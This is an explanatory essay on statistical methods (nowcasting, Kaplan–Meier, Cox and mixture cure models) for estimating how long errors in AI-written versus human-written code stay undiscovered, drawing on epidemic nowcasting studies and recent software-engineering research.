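A chart by report date shows no false drop in recent cases because nobody can add a report to a day that has passed. But in the state health authority data used in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020), the people reported on one day had fallen ill on many different days. The median delay between falling ill and being reported was seven days, and for a quarter of cases it was 11 days or more. So a chart by report date can keep rising for a while after an outbreak has begun to shrink.

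The German hospital figure also combined two delays, one from the positive test to admission and one from admission to the report. If two delays are independent, we can find the chance that they total *d* days by multiplying the chance that the first lasts *k* days by the chance that the second lasts *d* − *k* days, then adding up these products for every *k* from 0 to *d*. *Understanding delay distributions in EpiNow2*, epiforecasts' guide to epidemic software, combines delays this way.

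For errors, it's better to estimate the time until someone notices and the time from noticing to the report being recorded separately before combining them, because they change for different reasons. If a shop hires more support staff, complaints will reach the tracker sooner, but customers won't notice a rounding fault any sooner.

### A nowcast step by step

Günther and colleagues produced a new nowcast for Bavaria every day. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the reports so far with assumptions about how cases and delays behave, and gives a range of probable values for each day's true count. The same model could estimate how many errors a team discovered each day, including those not yet in its tracker.

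1. **Fill in missing dates.** Only 13,071 of 29,246 Bavarian cases had a usable date of first symptoms. The researchers drew the others at random from a distribution of delays fitted to the complete cases, which depended on the patient's age and on the week and weekday of the report.
2. **Assume a smooth curve for the true counts.** Let λₜ be the expected number of cases that begin on day *t*. The logarithm of λₜ equals the previous day's value plus a random step, usually a small one, so the count can rise or fall but seldom jumps.
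3. **Model the delay.** Let hₜ,d be the chance that a case from day *t* is reported after exactly *d* days, given that it has waited at least that long. This is a hazard, and it gives the share of cases reported after each delay: pₜ,₀ = hₜ,₀, and pₜ,d = (1 − pₜ,₀ − … − pₜ,d₋₁) × hₜ,d. The hazard depends on the weekday and follows a trend that can change direction every two weeks. The longest delay in the model is 21 days.
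4. **Allow for extra variation.** The number of cases from day *t* reported after *d* days has mean λₜpₜ,d and follows a negative binomial distribution. This resembles the Poisson distribution but has a larger variance, μ + μ²/φ instead of μ, where μ is the mean and φ controls the extra variation.
5. **Simulate the missing reports.** The software draws thousands of combinations of curve, delays and missing counts that fit the data. Adding the missing counts to the reports so far gives a range for each day's total.

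The smooth curve matters most when few reports have arrived. Suppose a team's tracker has 12 of the errors discovered last week, and 40% of discoveries normally reach it that quickly. Dividing 12 by 0.4 gives a total of 30, so 18 more should follow. But if the team discovered about 20 errors the week before, and its weekly rate typically changes by around 20%, the most probable rate for last week is 22.5. The model would then predict only 13 or 14 more.

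A random walk like the one in step 2 is equally likely to rise or fall, so it lags behind steady growth. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* tests a curve that can continue a trend and finds less bias, though a little remains during exponential growth or decline. This bias should be a minor problem for weekly counts of errors when delays are short, since even counts that double every ten weeks grow only 7% a week.

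The extra variation in step 4 probably matters more for errors than for disease cases, since people often find errors in batches. With a mean of 100 and φ of 10, the negative binomial has a standard deviation of 33, compared with 10 for the Poisson. In *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, negative binomial nowcasts based on the latest two weeks were closer to the true count than Poisson nowcasts, and their intervals contained it more often.

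### Why keep old copies of the database?

To test a nowcast, an analyst needs a snapshot, which is a dated copy of the database as it stood on the day of the nowcast. Today's database is a poor substitute because people change old entries. In Bavaria, 50–60% of cases from recent weeks had no symptom onset date, but that share fell as staff followed up on the cases. A model tested on the finished records would have far better data than anyone had at the time.

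Entries can also disappear. On 12 and 13 January 2022, a number of hospitalisations vanished from Bremen's records, presumably because someone had entered them by mistake. The nowcasts up to 11 January were therefore much too high, but the final data don't show why. Engineers similarly revise bug tracker entries when they merge duplicates, close false alarms or attribute a fault to a different change.

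If a database doesn't record when each entry arrived, the only way to measure the reporting delay is to compare successive snapshots. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* describes a project that began saving its own copies of the official weekly counts in March 2024, because the official system revises each week's figure for up to about ten weeks. A team that delegates work to agents could save a copy of its tracker every week with almost no effort, but it couldn't recreate missed copies later.

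### How accurate are nowcasts?

Wolffram and colleagues ran the German comparison in real time and published their evaluation plan in advance. From 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight teams, including one at a newspaper, estimated the final hospital figure for each day and the 28 days before it. The score penalised both wide intervals and intervals that missed the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty for missing by one case was 40 times the penalty for making the interval one case wider. By this score, most methods removed about 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, and the best removed about 90%.

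The intervals were much less reliable. Nearly every method's 95% intervals contained the final figure less than 95% of the time, and for dates four weeks earlier, some methods' intervals rarely did. Most teams had assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days, so they left out the slowest ones. One team's results improved when it later reran its model with a limit of 80 days and more past data. The two methods with the most realistic intervals based them on the size of each method's past errors.

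In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) rescaled the part of the German nowcasts that predicted missing reports, using past nowcasts to choose the scale. If 100 cases are in the data and the nowcast's upper limit is 150, a scale of 1.4 raises that limit to 170. Rescaling improved almost every method. A plain average of all eight methods was still more accurate than any single one, and more elaborate weightings improved accuracy little further or not at all.

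Sudden changes in reporting caused larger errors in the nowcasts. In November 2021 hospitals in Saxony were so overloaded that reporting slowed, and most methods underestimated the number of patients. Nowcasts were also too low just after Easter. The best single method predicted hospitalisations from positive tests. Its estimates were too high in January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant was sending a smaller share of people who tested positive to hospital. A Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate can go wrong in the same way after the AI model changes.

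A simple method is sometimes enough. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, combined the chain ladder with intervals based on past errors. While checking their program against the simple method in the German comparison, they found a bug in the earlier code that had made the simple method's results worse. On the German data, the new program's 50% intervals contained the true figure 55% of the time. On norovirus cases in England, two more complex statistical models had error scores 35% and 11% lower than the simple method's, while repeating the previous week's numbers gave a score more than twice as high.

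The next table compares the stated coverage of intervals with how often they contained the true count.

| Data | Reported at first | Nowcast | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, Puerto Rico | 4% in the first week | McGough and colleagues | 95% | 87% |
| Influenza-like illness, US | 82% in the first week | McGough and colleagues | 95% | 100% |
| Influenza-like illness, US | 82% in the first week | Older method tested by McGough and colleagues | 95% | 0% |
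| COVID-19 hospitalisations, Germany | 50–60% on the same day | Johnson and colleagues | 95% | 96% |
| Norovirus, England | About 80% by the end of the week | Johnson and colleagues | 90% | 90% |

The older influenza method's intervals never contained the true count, although its central estimates were slightly better than those of McGough and colleagues. Dengue is the closest of these examples to hidden errors, because so few cases are visible at first. McGough and colleagues' central estimates were off by about eight times as much for dengue as for influenza, relative to the size of the counts.

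Even dengue reports arrive within weeks or months, and the dengue nowcasts could draw on two years of past reports. Johnson and colleagues' program by default uses three times as much history as the longest delay. By that rule, if reports reach a tracker within six weeks of discovery, 18 weeks of records are enough to nowcast discoveries. If errors can stay hidden for two years, nowcasting them by the date they were made would take six years of records. A more realistic aim is to estimate how many of each month's errors people will find within 90 days, which takes about nine months of records. Wolffram and colleagues came to favour a fixed cutoff like this, partly because the German data were still changing after 100 days.

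A team without enough history might borrow delays from another group, for example by assuming that people find agents' errors as quickly as they find colleagues' errors. Johnson and colleagues tested borrowed delays in Germany by applying national delays to each age group. The error score rose by 14% overall and more than doubled for children under five, whose cases had unusually short delays.

### What do the Vibe Security Radar's counts show?

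Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, which lists published security flaws traced to AI-written code, seems to show a steep rise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the Radar linked AI tools to 6 flaws published in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The March count could be missing published flaws that the Radar had not yet confirmed, and the article appeared before the month ended. Both gaps would make the March count too low, so they can't explain the rise.

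The total has changed little since. It was 74 on 20 March, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* later listed 78, but in June its coverage still ended on 24 March. The four extra cases could be new disclosures from those last few days or additions to earlier months. Comparing copies of the monthly chart saved on both dates would show which.

The counts for earlier months could well change. The Vibe Security Radar can analyse a flaw only if it finds the code change that fixed it, and it had one for 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned. As more fixes become available, old advisories can add cases to past months. A change in method could also add or remove cases. The site's description of its method lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the AI model that checks each case, while its list of recent cases gives GPT-5.4.

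The growth rate is also very uncertain. Going from 6 to 35 in two months means doubling about every 24 days. If each disclosure were independent, the underlying growth could be from 2.4-fold to 17-fold (a 95% interval). At the low end, growth in AI-written code could explain the rise, since the fastest published estimate is that AI-attributed commits double every six weeks, or grow about 2.5-fold in two months. The true uncertainty is larger because disclosures aren't independent. Five of the ten most recent cases on the site are in a single project, the AI assistant OpenClaw.

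Even exact counts of flaws by month of publication would not show when the flaws were made, because very different histories can give the same counts. Each month's count is the sum, over all earlier months, of the number of flaws made in a month times the share published after that delay.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| First history: flaws made | 8 | 22 | 48 |
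| Second history: flaws made | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second history: share of hidden flaws published | 5% | 13% | 32% |

In the first history, developers introduced 4 flaws in December, and people published half of each month's new flaws that month and the other half the next. AI tools then introduced six times as many flaws in March as in January. In the second, 100 hidden flaws already existed at the start of January. Developers added new flaws at a constant rate, and the whole rise came from people finding and publishing flaws faster.

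Under either history, all 78 flaws were made before they were published. If the Radar has attributed them correctly, at least 78 had therefore been made by 24 March. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number of cases is probably five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700. That estimate allows for AI tools that leave no signature and for developers who remove the signature. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories, but the Radar could confirm only about 20 as AI-related. Undiscovered flaws would add to the 400 to 700.

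Georgia Tech could narrow the possibilities by publishing a table of flaws by month of origin and month of publication, since it already traces each flaw to the change that introduced it. One OpenClaw flaw on the list affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, so it was probably no more than about a month old when it was counted. If most of the March flaws were that young, the second history would be hard to defend, because it requires many flaws from before January. The table would also provide the triangle needed for a nowcast, although most coding agents are too new for the table to show much about flaws that take more than a year to surface.

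## Are errors in AI-written work found later than errors in human-written work?

Nobody has yet shown whether errors in AI-written code take longer to find than errors in human-written code. Several studies have followed both kinds of code after developers accepted it, and two found that changes made by AI agents needed more bug fixes than human changes in the first weeks and months. This could be because agents make more errors, because their errors are found sooner, or both. None of the studies followed code for much longer than a year.

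These studies start from the work, like the shop's follow-up file, so standard survival methods apply.

### Following changes until someone finds an error

Suppose the shop follows eight changes by agents and eight by people for at most 90 days each. People find errors in three of the agents' changes, after 10, 30 and 60 days. They find nothing in the other five, two of which are only 20 and 40 days old, while three reach 90 days. In the changes made by people, they find errors in two, after 45 and 80 days. They find nothing in the other six, one of which is only 70 days old, while five reach 90 days.

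The Kaplan–Meier estimator turns such a record into a curve:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all discovery ages up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of changes that have reached a given age with nothing found, and dᵢ is the number in which someone finds an error at that age. S(t) now refers to changes instead of errors, so it includes changes with nothing wrong. For the agents' changes, S(60) is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 0.55. The estimated share with a known error by day 60 is 45%, compared with 37.5% (three out of eight) if the analyst ignores that two changes are less than 60 days old. The calculation assumes that people will find errors in newer changes at the same rate as they did in older changes of the same age, which may be wrong if the team has just switched to a better model.

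The log-rank test checks whether two such curves differ by more than chance would explain. If agents' and people's changes had the same hazard, each error discovered would be equally likely to be in any change still under observation.

| Day | Error found in a change by | Agents' changes under observation | People's changes under observation | Chance it falls on an agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
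| 10 | an agent | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 30 | an agent | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 45 | a person | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 60 | an agent | 4 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 80 | a person | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to 1.96, so we would expect about two of the five errors to be in agents' changes, but there are three. The standard deviation of that count is 1.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

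The Cox proportional-hazards model estimates how large the difference is. It assumes that the hazard for agents' changes is a fixed multiple of the hazard for people's changes at every age:

h(t) for agents' changes = exp(β) × h₀(t)

The hazard for people's changes, h₀(t), can have any shape. The multiple, θ = exp(β), is called the hazard ratio. When *a* changes by agents and *b* changes by people are under observation, the next discovery is in an agent's change with probability θa/(θa + b). The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed series of discoveries most probable. Here it is 2.4, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 14.

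Analysts can also stratify by project, which gives each project its own h₀(t). They then compare agents' changes only with people's changes in the same project, which matters because code is rewritten constantly in some projects and hardly at all in others.

### More errors or slower discovery?

A higher hazard can result from more changes containing errors rather than from errors being found faster. The share of changes with a known error at age t is pF(t), where p is the share that contain an error and F(t) is the share of those errors found by that age. Following changes over time measures only this product, not p and F(t) separately.

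Suppose 10% of people's changes contain an error and these errors take 6 months to find on average, while 20% of agents' changes contain an error and these take 12 months. If each faulty change has one error and the hazard of discovery is constant within each group, errors in both groups are initially found at a rate of 1.67 per 100 changes per month.

| Months since the change | Known errors, people's changes | Known errors, agents' changes |
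|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| 12 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| 24 | 9.8% | 17.3% |

At three months the groups look nearly the same, and an analyst would need about 26,000 changes of each kind to tell them apart reliably. But the agents' changes still contain 15.6 undetected errors per 100, compared with 6.1 per 100 in the people's changes.

The hazard ratio is misleading later on too. Agents' errors take people twice as long to find, and more of them are left to find. The ratio starts at 1 and reaches about 2.8 after a year, which an analyst could misread as a sign that people find these errors sooner.

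If both groups had errors in 10% of changes and only the time to detection differed, the ratio would start at 0.5 and pass 1 between the eighth and ninth month. Researchers who ended a study after six months would find a ratio below 1 and couldn't tell whether agents had made fewer errors or errors that were harder to find.

### Does AI-written code last longer?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. It measured the time from when each line was merged until a later commit changed or deleted it. The study ended on 31 December 2025, at least five months after every merge. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines. Within the same project, the hazard ratio for agent-written lines was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so they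 lasted somewhat longer.

However, the ratio fell over time, from 1.01 in the first 14 days to 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards. The overall figure of 0.83 is an average of these. Over the first 90 days, agents' lines stayed unmodified for only 0.8 days longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of the late difference may come from when the changes were merged. The lower ratio is due to what the study calls supervised assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, whose work a developer directs and reviews. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for their pull requests and 9 April for people's, so day 90 typically fell in mid-September for the assistants' changes and in early July for people's. If the projects were less active in autumn, the ratio would fall late in the study even if the code were identical.

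Rahman and Shihab tested this by comparing lines only with others merged in the same project and month. The ratio for supervised assistants rose from 0.76 to 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). Only 128 of the 657 combinations of project and month contained both kinds of pull request, so this result doesn't show that the difference was an artefact. A looser check, which kept only pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards, gave a ratio of 0.70 for all agents together.

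The choice of files also matters. Adjusting for how often people had recently edited each file, and for other factors, removed about a quarter of the difference. Assistants put a larger share of their lines in test files than people did (35.6% against 24.1%), and lines in test files tend to last longer.

The result also depends on weighting. The main analysis counts every pull request equally, however many lines it has. If every line counts equally instead, the ratio is 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. This second result depends heavily on a few very large pull requests, because one later commit can rewrite thousands of their lines at once. The largest human pull request in the study added more than 34,000 lines, and a single pull request supplied 41.6% of the lines by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. Neither weighting is wrong, since weighting by pull request describes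 the typical pull request and weighting by line describes the typical line.

The January 2026 version of the same study concluded that AI-written code survives significantly longer, whereas the current version concludes only that developers don't replace it sooner. The January version followed 210,184 lines in 201 projects and gave a similar ratio, 0.842, with an interval of 0.833 to 0.852. That interval is about a tenth as wide as the current one, apparently because the earlier analysis treated lines from the same pull request as independent. The earlier analysis also compared code across projects instead of within them. The gap in the share of lines modified was 15.4 percentage points then and is 6.5 now. In January, lines by Cursor and Claude Code were the least likely to be modified. The current ratios for both are above 1, although neither tool has enough pull requests for a reliable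 estimate.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a later re-analysis, tried 88 combinations of reasonable choices, such as how to track a line that moves and whether to compare within projects. For supervised assistants, the code lasted longer in 24 of 44 analyses and less long in one, with no significant difference in the other 19. For Devin, there was no difference in 40 of 44. The advantage for supervised assistants is therefore probably real in these projects, but its size is uncertain.

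But developers also modify code for reasons other than fixing errors, such as adding features or renaming things, and a line with a hidden error stays untouched. Agents' lines would therefore last longer if they were sound or if their errors were hard to notice.

Rahman and Shihab tried to separate these explanations by asking why people had modified the code. They reasoned that if agents' errors were surfacing late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that modified agents' code. The shares were 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's, and they concluded that there was no sign of late-surfacing errors within the period they studied. This is a weak test. The data end in 2025 and can't include fixes for errors that surface later, so slow discovery could just as well lower the share at first. The share also depends on how much other work people do on the code. If they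 add fewer features to agents' files, the share will rise even if they fix no more bugs.

### Do agents' lines need more bug fixes?

The timing of bug fixes is a closer measure of when errors are discovered than the timing of all changes. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within projects, the hazard ratio for agents' lines compared with people's was 1.11 for changes of any kind (interval 0.85 to 1.45) and 1.51 for bug fixes (interval 1.06 to 2.16). By day 180, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

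These percentages are again values of pF(t), so several explanations fit them. Agents may have made about 50% more errors, with the same latencies, or a similar number that people found sooner. They could also have made many more errors that take longer to find, as in the invented example. The gap between the curves opens soon after merging, and the curves then run roughly parallel, which suggests that the extra fixes are mostly early ones. But when Xia and Miller split the data at 21 days, they could not distinguish the early ratio from the late one.

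The finding also depends on how the researchers decide which commits are bug fixes. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. One of the two researchers checked 100 commits by hand and agreed with the resulting labels almost perfectly. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their own data, the ratio for bug fixes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. They had labelled 618 commits by hand, and the language models' labels matched those far better than the keyword-based labels did, so 1.37 is the more credible figure. It is in the same direction as Xia and Miller's result but doesn't confirm it.

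Some of the code counted as human-written probably contains AI suggestions that left no trace. Xia and Miller point out that this would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### A company's follow-up fixes

At the company that set out to double its output with AI, He and colleagues looked at what developers did after merging a pull request labelled as AI-authored. If the pull request contained errors, they would expect the developer to return with a bug fix. But developers who use AI open more pull requests of every kind, so bug fixes would increase even if the merged pull request had no errors.

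The study therefore used new features as a placebo outcome, one that should not respond to the thing under study. An error in one change gives its author no reason to add an unrelated feature, so extra errors should raise bug fixes relative to features. The study found no statistically significant rise, with differences of 0.3 percentage points within 7 days of the merge (p = 0.78) and 0.6 within 14 days (p = 0.63).

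The placebo controls for the general increase in activity, but the test could still miss many errors. It counts only fixes by the original author, and it links a fix to an earlier change only because both are in the same repository. The company's staff also chose which pull requests to label as AI-authored and may have favoured safer ones. He and colleagues call the result suggestive and say that such short-term measures miss defects. They conclude from their evidence as a whole only that quality did not suddenly drop.

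Two weeks is also too short to learn much about latency. In the invented example, people would have found errors in 0.74% of human-written changes and 0.75% of agent-written changes after 14 days, although the agent-written changes contained twice as many errors.

He and colleagues also estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell how many of these fixes repaired old errors and how many repaired new AI-written code. The rise in fixes could be good news if AI is helping developers clear a backlog of old bugs.

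### Did newer code have as long to go wrong?

In their census of AI commits, Khosravani and Mockus looked at each human bug fix, found the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had written it. They then divided agents' share of these previous commits by agents' share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that agents' commits came before bug fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding tool.

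In the census, agents' commits appear to cause fewer bugs, but they are also newer, so their errors have had less time to surface. In the earlier example where agents' and people's work differed only in growth, 26.5% of the errors in agents' work had been found, compared with 59.1% of those in people's work. That is a ratio of 0.45, which lies between the census's ratios for OpenHands and Aider. Growth alone could therefore produce ratios of about this size, but the census's method differs too much from the example to tell how much of the result growth explains.

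The method may also be especially likely to miss errors that take a long time to fix. Suppose an agent introduces a fault in March, a person edits another part of the file in July, and someone fixes the fault in November. The method attributes the fault to the person because the July commit is the last one before the fix. Khosravani and Mockus checked for this by tracing the faulty lines in 357 cases, and the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible 99% of the time. But the simple method attributed only 2.0% of the cases (about seven) to agents, and line tracing only 1.1% (about four), so the high agreement is weak evidence that the simple method identifies agents' errors correctly.

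Counting only human bug fixes also lowers the ratios. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. If the same were true here, including agents' fixes could roughly double the ratios. Claude Code's ratio would still be below 1, but Aider's would be slightly above 1.

Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their quality evidence. Between 15% and 46% of later commits are missing from their database, so the commit they found was often not the actual previous commit. They also compared reverts, where developers undo a commit completely. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's in the same projects, but developers reverted OpenHands's commits more often than people's (1.4% against 1.0%).

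The same problem affects claims that agents' code is improving. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs and compares agents with people in each quarter. It reports that the share of pull requests that introduced a bug fell, and suggests better AI models as a possible reason. But the newest quarters will look best unless every pull request has had the same amount of time for its bugs to be found and fixed.

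Xia and Miller handled this better. In their raw data, 75.8% of agents' lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of people's. Yet the hazard ratio for changes of any kind was slightly above 1. One likely reason is that agents' lines were younger, which the Cox model takes into account. Xia and Miller also repeated the comparison from August 2025, when both groups were well represented, and found similar gaps at 90, 180 and 270 days.

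### What the timing of fixes shows

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, come closest to measuring how long errors take to be found. They looked for pull requests that fixed a specific earlier pull request within 30 days. A candidate had to have a bug-fix label and edit at least one of the same files, excluding files that nearly every pull request changes. Two of the researchers judged 50 candidates by hand, and a language model then judged the other 4,716. In further checks, about 90% of the fixes the model accepted were genuine.

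The study left out pull requests merged less than 30 days before the end of the data, so that the rest had equal time to be fixed. During the period with data on both groups, 3.68% of the 2,012 pull requests by AI agents needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

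In their Kaplan–Meier curves, about half of each group's fixes in the first 30 days came within a week. This estimates F(7)/F(30), the share of errors found within 30 days that were found within a week. The ratio doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't confuse more errors with slower discovery. Agents' errors were apparently more common, but those found within a month were found about as quickly as people's.

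That result can't be extended to slower errors. With a constant hazard, the share of errors found within 30 days that were found in the first 7, F(7)/F(30), would be 24.8% for a mean latency of 6 months and 24.1% for a mean of 12 months. These would be hard to tell apart even in a much larger study, and this one had only 74 pull requests by agents and 95 by people with a fix in the shared period. The observed share of about half suggests that many of the fixes were for conspicuous errors, which reveal little about how long the others stay hidden.

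Some of the fixes may not involve discovering an error. The same agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. When Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin had modified its own code, they judged that 14 belonged to the original work rather than to later maintenance. Seven continued the same feature or fix, and the other seven were each the next in a series of similar pull requests. Across all of Devin's changes to its own code, the median delay was 2.8 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' stricter test should exclude many of these changes, but an agent that corrects its own half-finished work within days would still make agents' errors look common and quickly found.

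The time from noticing an error to fixing it may also differ between AI-written and human-written work. If agents fix their errors within hours of someone noticing them, while people take several days to fix theirs, then equal times from introduction to fix would mean that the agents' errors were noticed later.

A better comparison would start with known errors, such as those that Liu and colleagues found in AI commits with automatic checkers. Researchers could run the same checkers on human commits in the same projects and see what share of the problems of each kind remained after 90 days, a year and two years. This would still measure removal instead of discovery, and only for problems that a checker can detect, but researchers would not mistake a difference in how many errors were made for a difference in how long they last.

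## What about errors that are never found?

Some errors are never found. If an AI agent at a lender wrongly turns down an applicant who would have repaid, the lender has no bad loan to investigate, and the applicant may assume the decision was right. Neither a list of found errors nor a follow-up file can show how many such errors there are, no matter how long the record covers. To estimate the number, someone has to recheck a random sample of finished work.

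### A model from cancer research

Statisticians usually analyse waiting times that may never end with a model from cancer research. In 1949 Boag, who was studying how long patients lived after treatment, proposed that treatment permanently cures some of them while the rest remain liable to die of the disease. Berkson and Gage developed the idea in 1952. The result is the mixture cure model:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

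π is the share of patients who are cured, and S₀(t) is the survival function of the rest. S₀(t) eventually falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at π. In 1982 Farewell let π depend on each patient's characteristics, such as age.

The simplest estimate of π is the height of the Kaplan–Meier curve at the end of the study. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) applies this to Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer and gets 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 48%. The other approach is to choose a family of curves for S₀ and find the π and the curve that make the data most probable. A patient who dies at time t contributes (1 − π)f₀(t) to the likelihood, where f₀ is the density that goes with S₀. A patient still alive at time t contributes π + (1 − π)S₀(t), because the analyst can't tell which group the patient belongs to.

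In the shop's follow-up file, the event is the discovery of an error in a change. The curve levels off because most changes contain no error, but π also includes faulty changes that nobody will ever catch. If p is the share of changes that contain an error and q is the never-found share of those errors, then

π = (1 − p) + pq

If 5% of changes contain an error and people eventually find every one, π is 95%. It is also 95% if half of all changes contain an error and people ever find only a tenth of them. If S₀ is the same in both cases, the two curves are identical at every age, so following the changes for longer would not distinguish the two cases. A higher plateau for agents' changes than for people's could therefore mean that fewer of the agents' changes contain errors, or that a larger share of their errors is never found.

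### Has the follow-up been long enough?

Estimating even π takes a long follow-up. If a study ends while events are still happening, the height of the curve includes people who will have the event later, so the estimate of π is too high. Boag's curve is nearly flat after 90 months, but one woman died at 120.6 months. Maller and colleagues cite a 2005 study of American cancer records that estimated the follow-up needed for one grade of breast tumour at about 26 years.

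In the 1990s Maller and Zhou devised tests of whether follow-up has been long enough. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, apply a recent version to 261 leukaemia patients, where the event is death, relapse or failure of the first treatment. The last event came at 4.60 years and the longest follow-up was 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. The test statistic is the number of other events in the period of the same length before the last event, which starts at 1.91 years. If the study had stopped while events were still frequent, the gap would be short and the count small. Here the count is 19, and a count above 9.41 is evidence of sufficient follow-up at the 5% level. The curve ends at 32.7%, and a fitted cure model gives almost the same π, 32.2%.

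Later methods do not require certainty. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, count follow-up as sufficient if no more than, say, 1% of the uncured would have the event after the study ends. To use their test, the analyst must name a time by which the event will almost certainly have happened if it ever does. Doctors may be able to do this for a well-known cancer, but it would be hard for software errors, since one Linux kernel bug lasted 19 years.

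*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate how much longer a study needs to run. The method is to fit a cure model and work out when S₀ will fall to a chosen level. The curve that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues fitted to the leukaemia patients reaches 1% after about five years, so 7.28 years was ample. But if the study is too short, the calculation relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

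In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) show that the tests can mislead badly. They simulated 5,000 people, none of them cured, whose hazard rose and fell in waves and came close to zero every four time units. With follow-up of two to three units, the survival curve levelled off at about 55%, and the data passed Maller and Zhou's tests for a cured group and for sufficient follow-up. With follow-up of six to seven units, the curve levelled off at about 25%, and the data passed both tests again.

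Errors could easily be discovered in waves. If a company makes a batch of changes in January and its auditors examine the accounts every December, the curve for that batch may be flat from spring to autumn. A change in how closely people watch for errors causes similar trouble. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients in which active monitoring lasted one year. Data from that year supported a cure model, but adding the less closely monitored months that followed reversed the conclusion.

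Pooling groups is another risk. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that follow-up can be sufficient for a whole dataset but insufficient for a group within it. Suppose the shop has five years of records on people's changes and nine months on agents' changes. A single curve for both could have a long plateau that comes entirely from people's changes.

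### A slow tail can look like a plateau

The next table shows two curves that would fit the same first year of records. In the first, people eventually find errors in 6.8% of changes, most of them within a year. The latencies follow a Weibull distribution (shape 0.88, scale 5.65 months), a common family in which the hazard can rise or fall with age. In the second, 4% of changes contain a conspicuous error that takes three months to find on average, and another 20% contain an obscure one that takes ten years. Each kind has a constant hazard.

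| Months since the change | Known errors, first curve | Known errors, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 24 | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| No limit | 6.8% | 24.0% |

The curves stay less than 0.1 percentage points apart throughout the first year. Even with 10,000 changes followed for the full year, the margin of error at month 12 would be about 0.5 points. The obscure errors are five times as common as the conspicuous ones, but so few surface in the first year that slightly slower discovery of ordinary errors would produce almost the same curve.

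The curves lead to different conclusions about a change that has gone a year without a known error. Maller and colleagues give π/S(t) as the probability that a patient who has reached time t without the event is cured. For the change, this is the probability that nobody will ever find an error in it, which is 99% under the first curve and 81% under the second.

A second year of records would distinguish these two curves, but it would not distinguish the first from a curve with an even slower tail. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) states this limit formally, finding no way to identify the distribution of event times beyond the last age at which an event could be observed.

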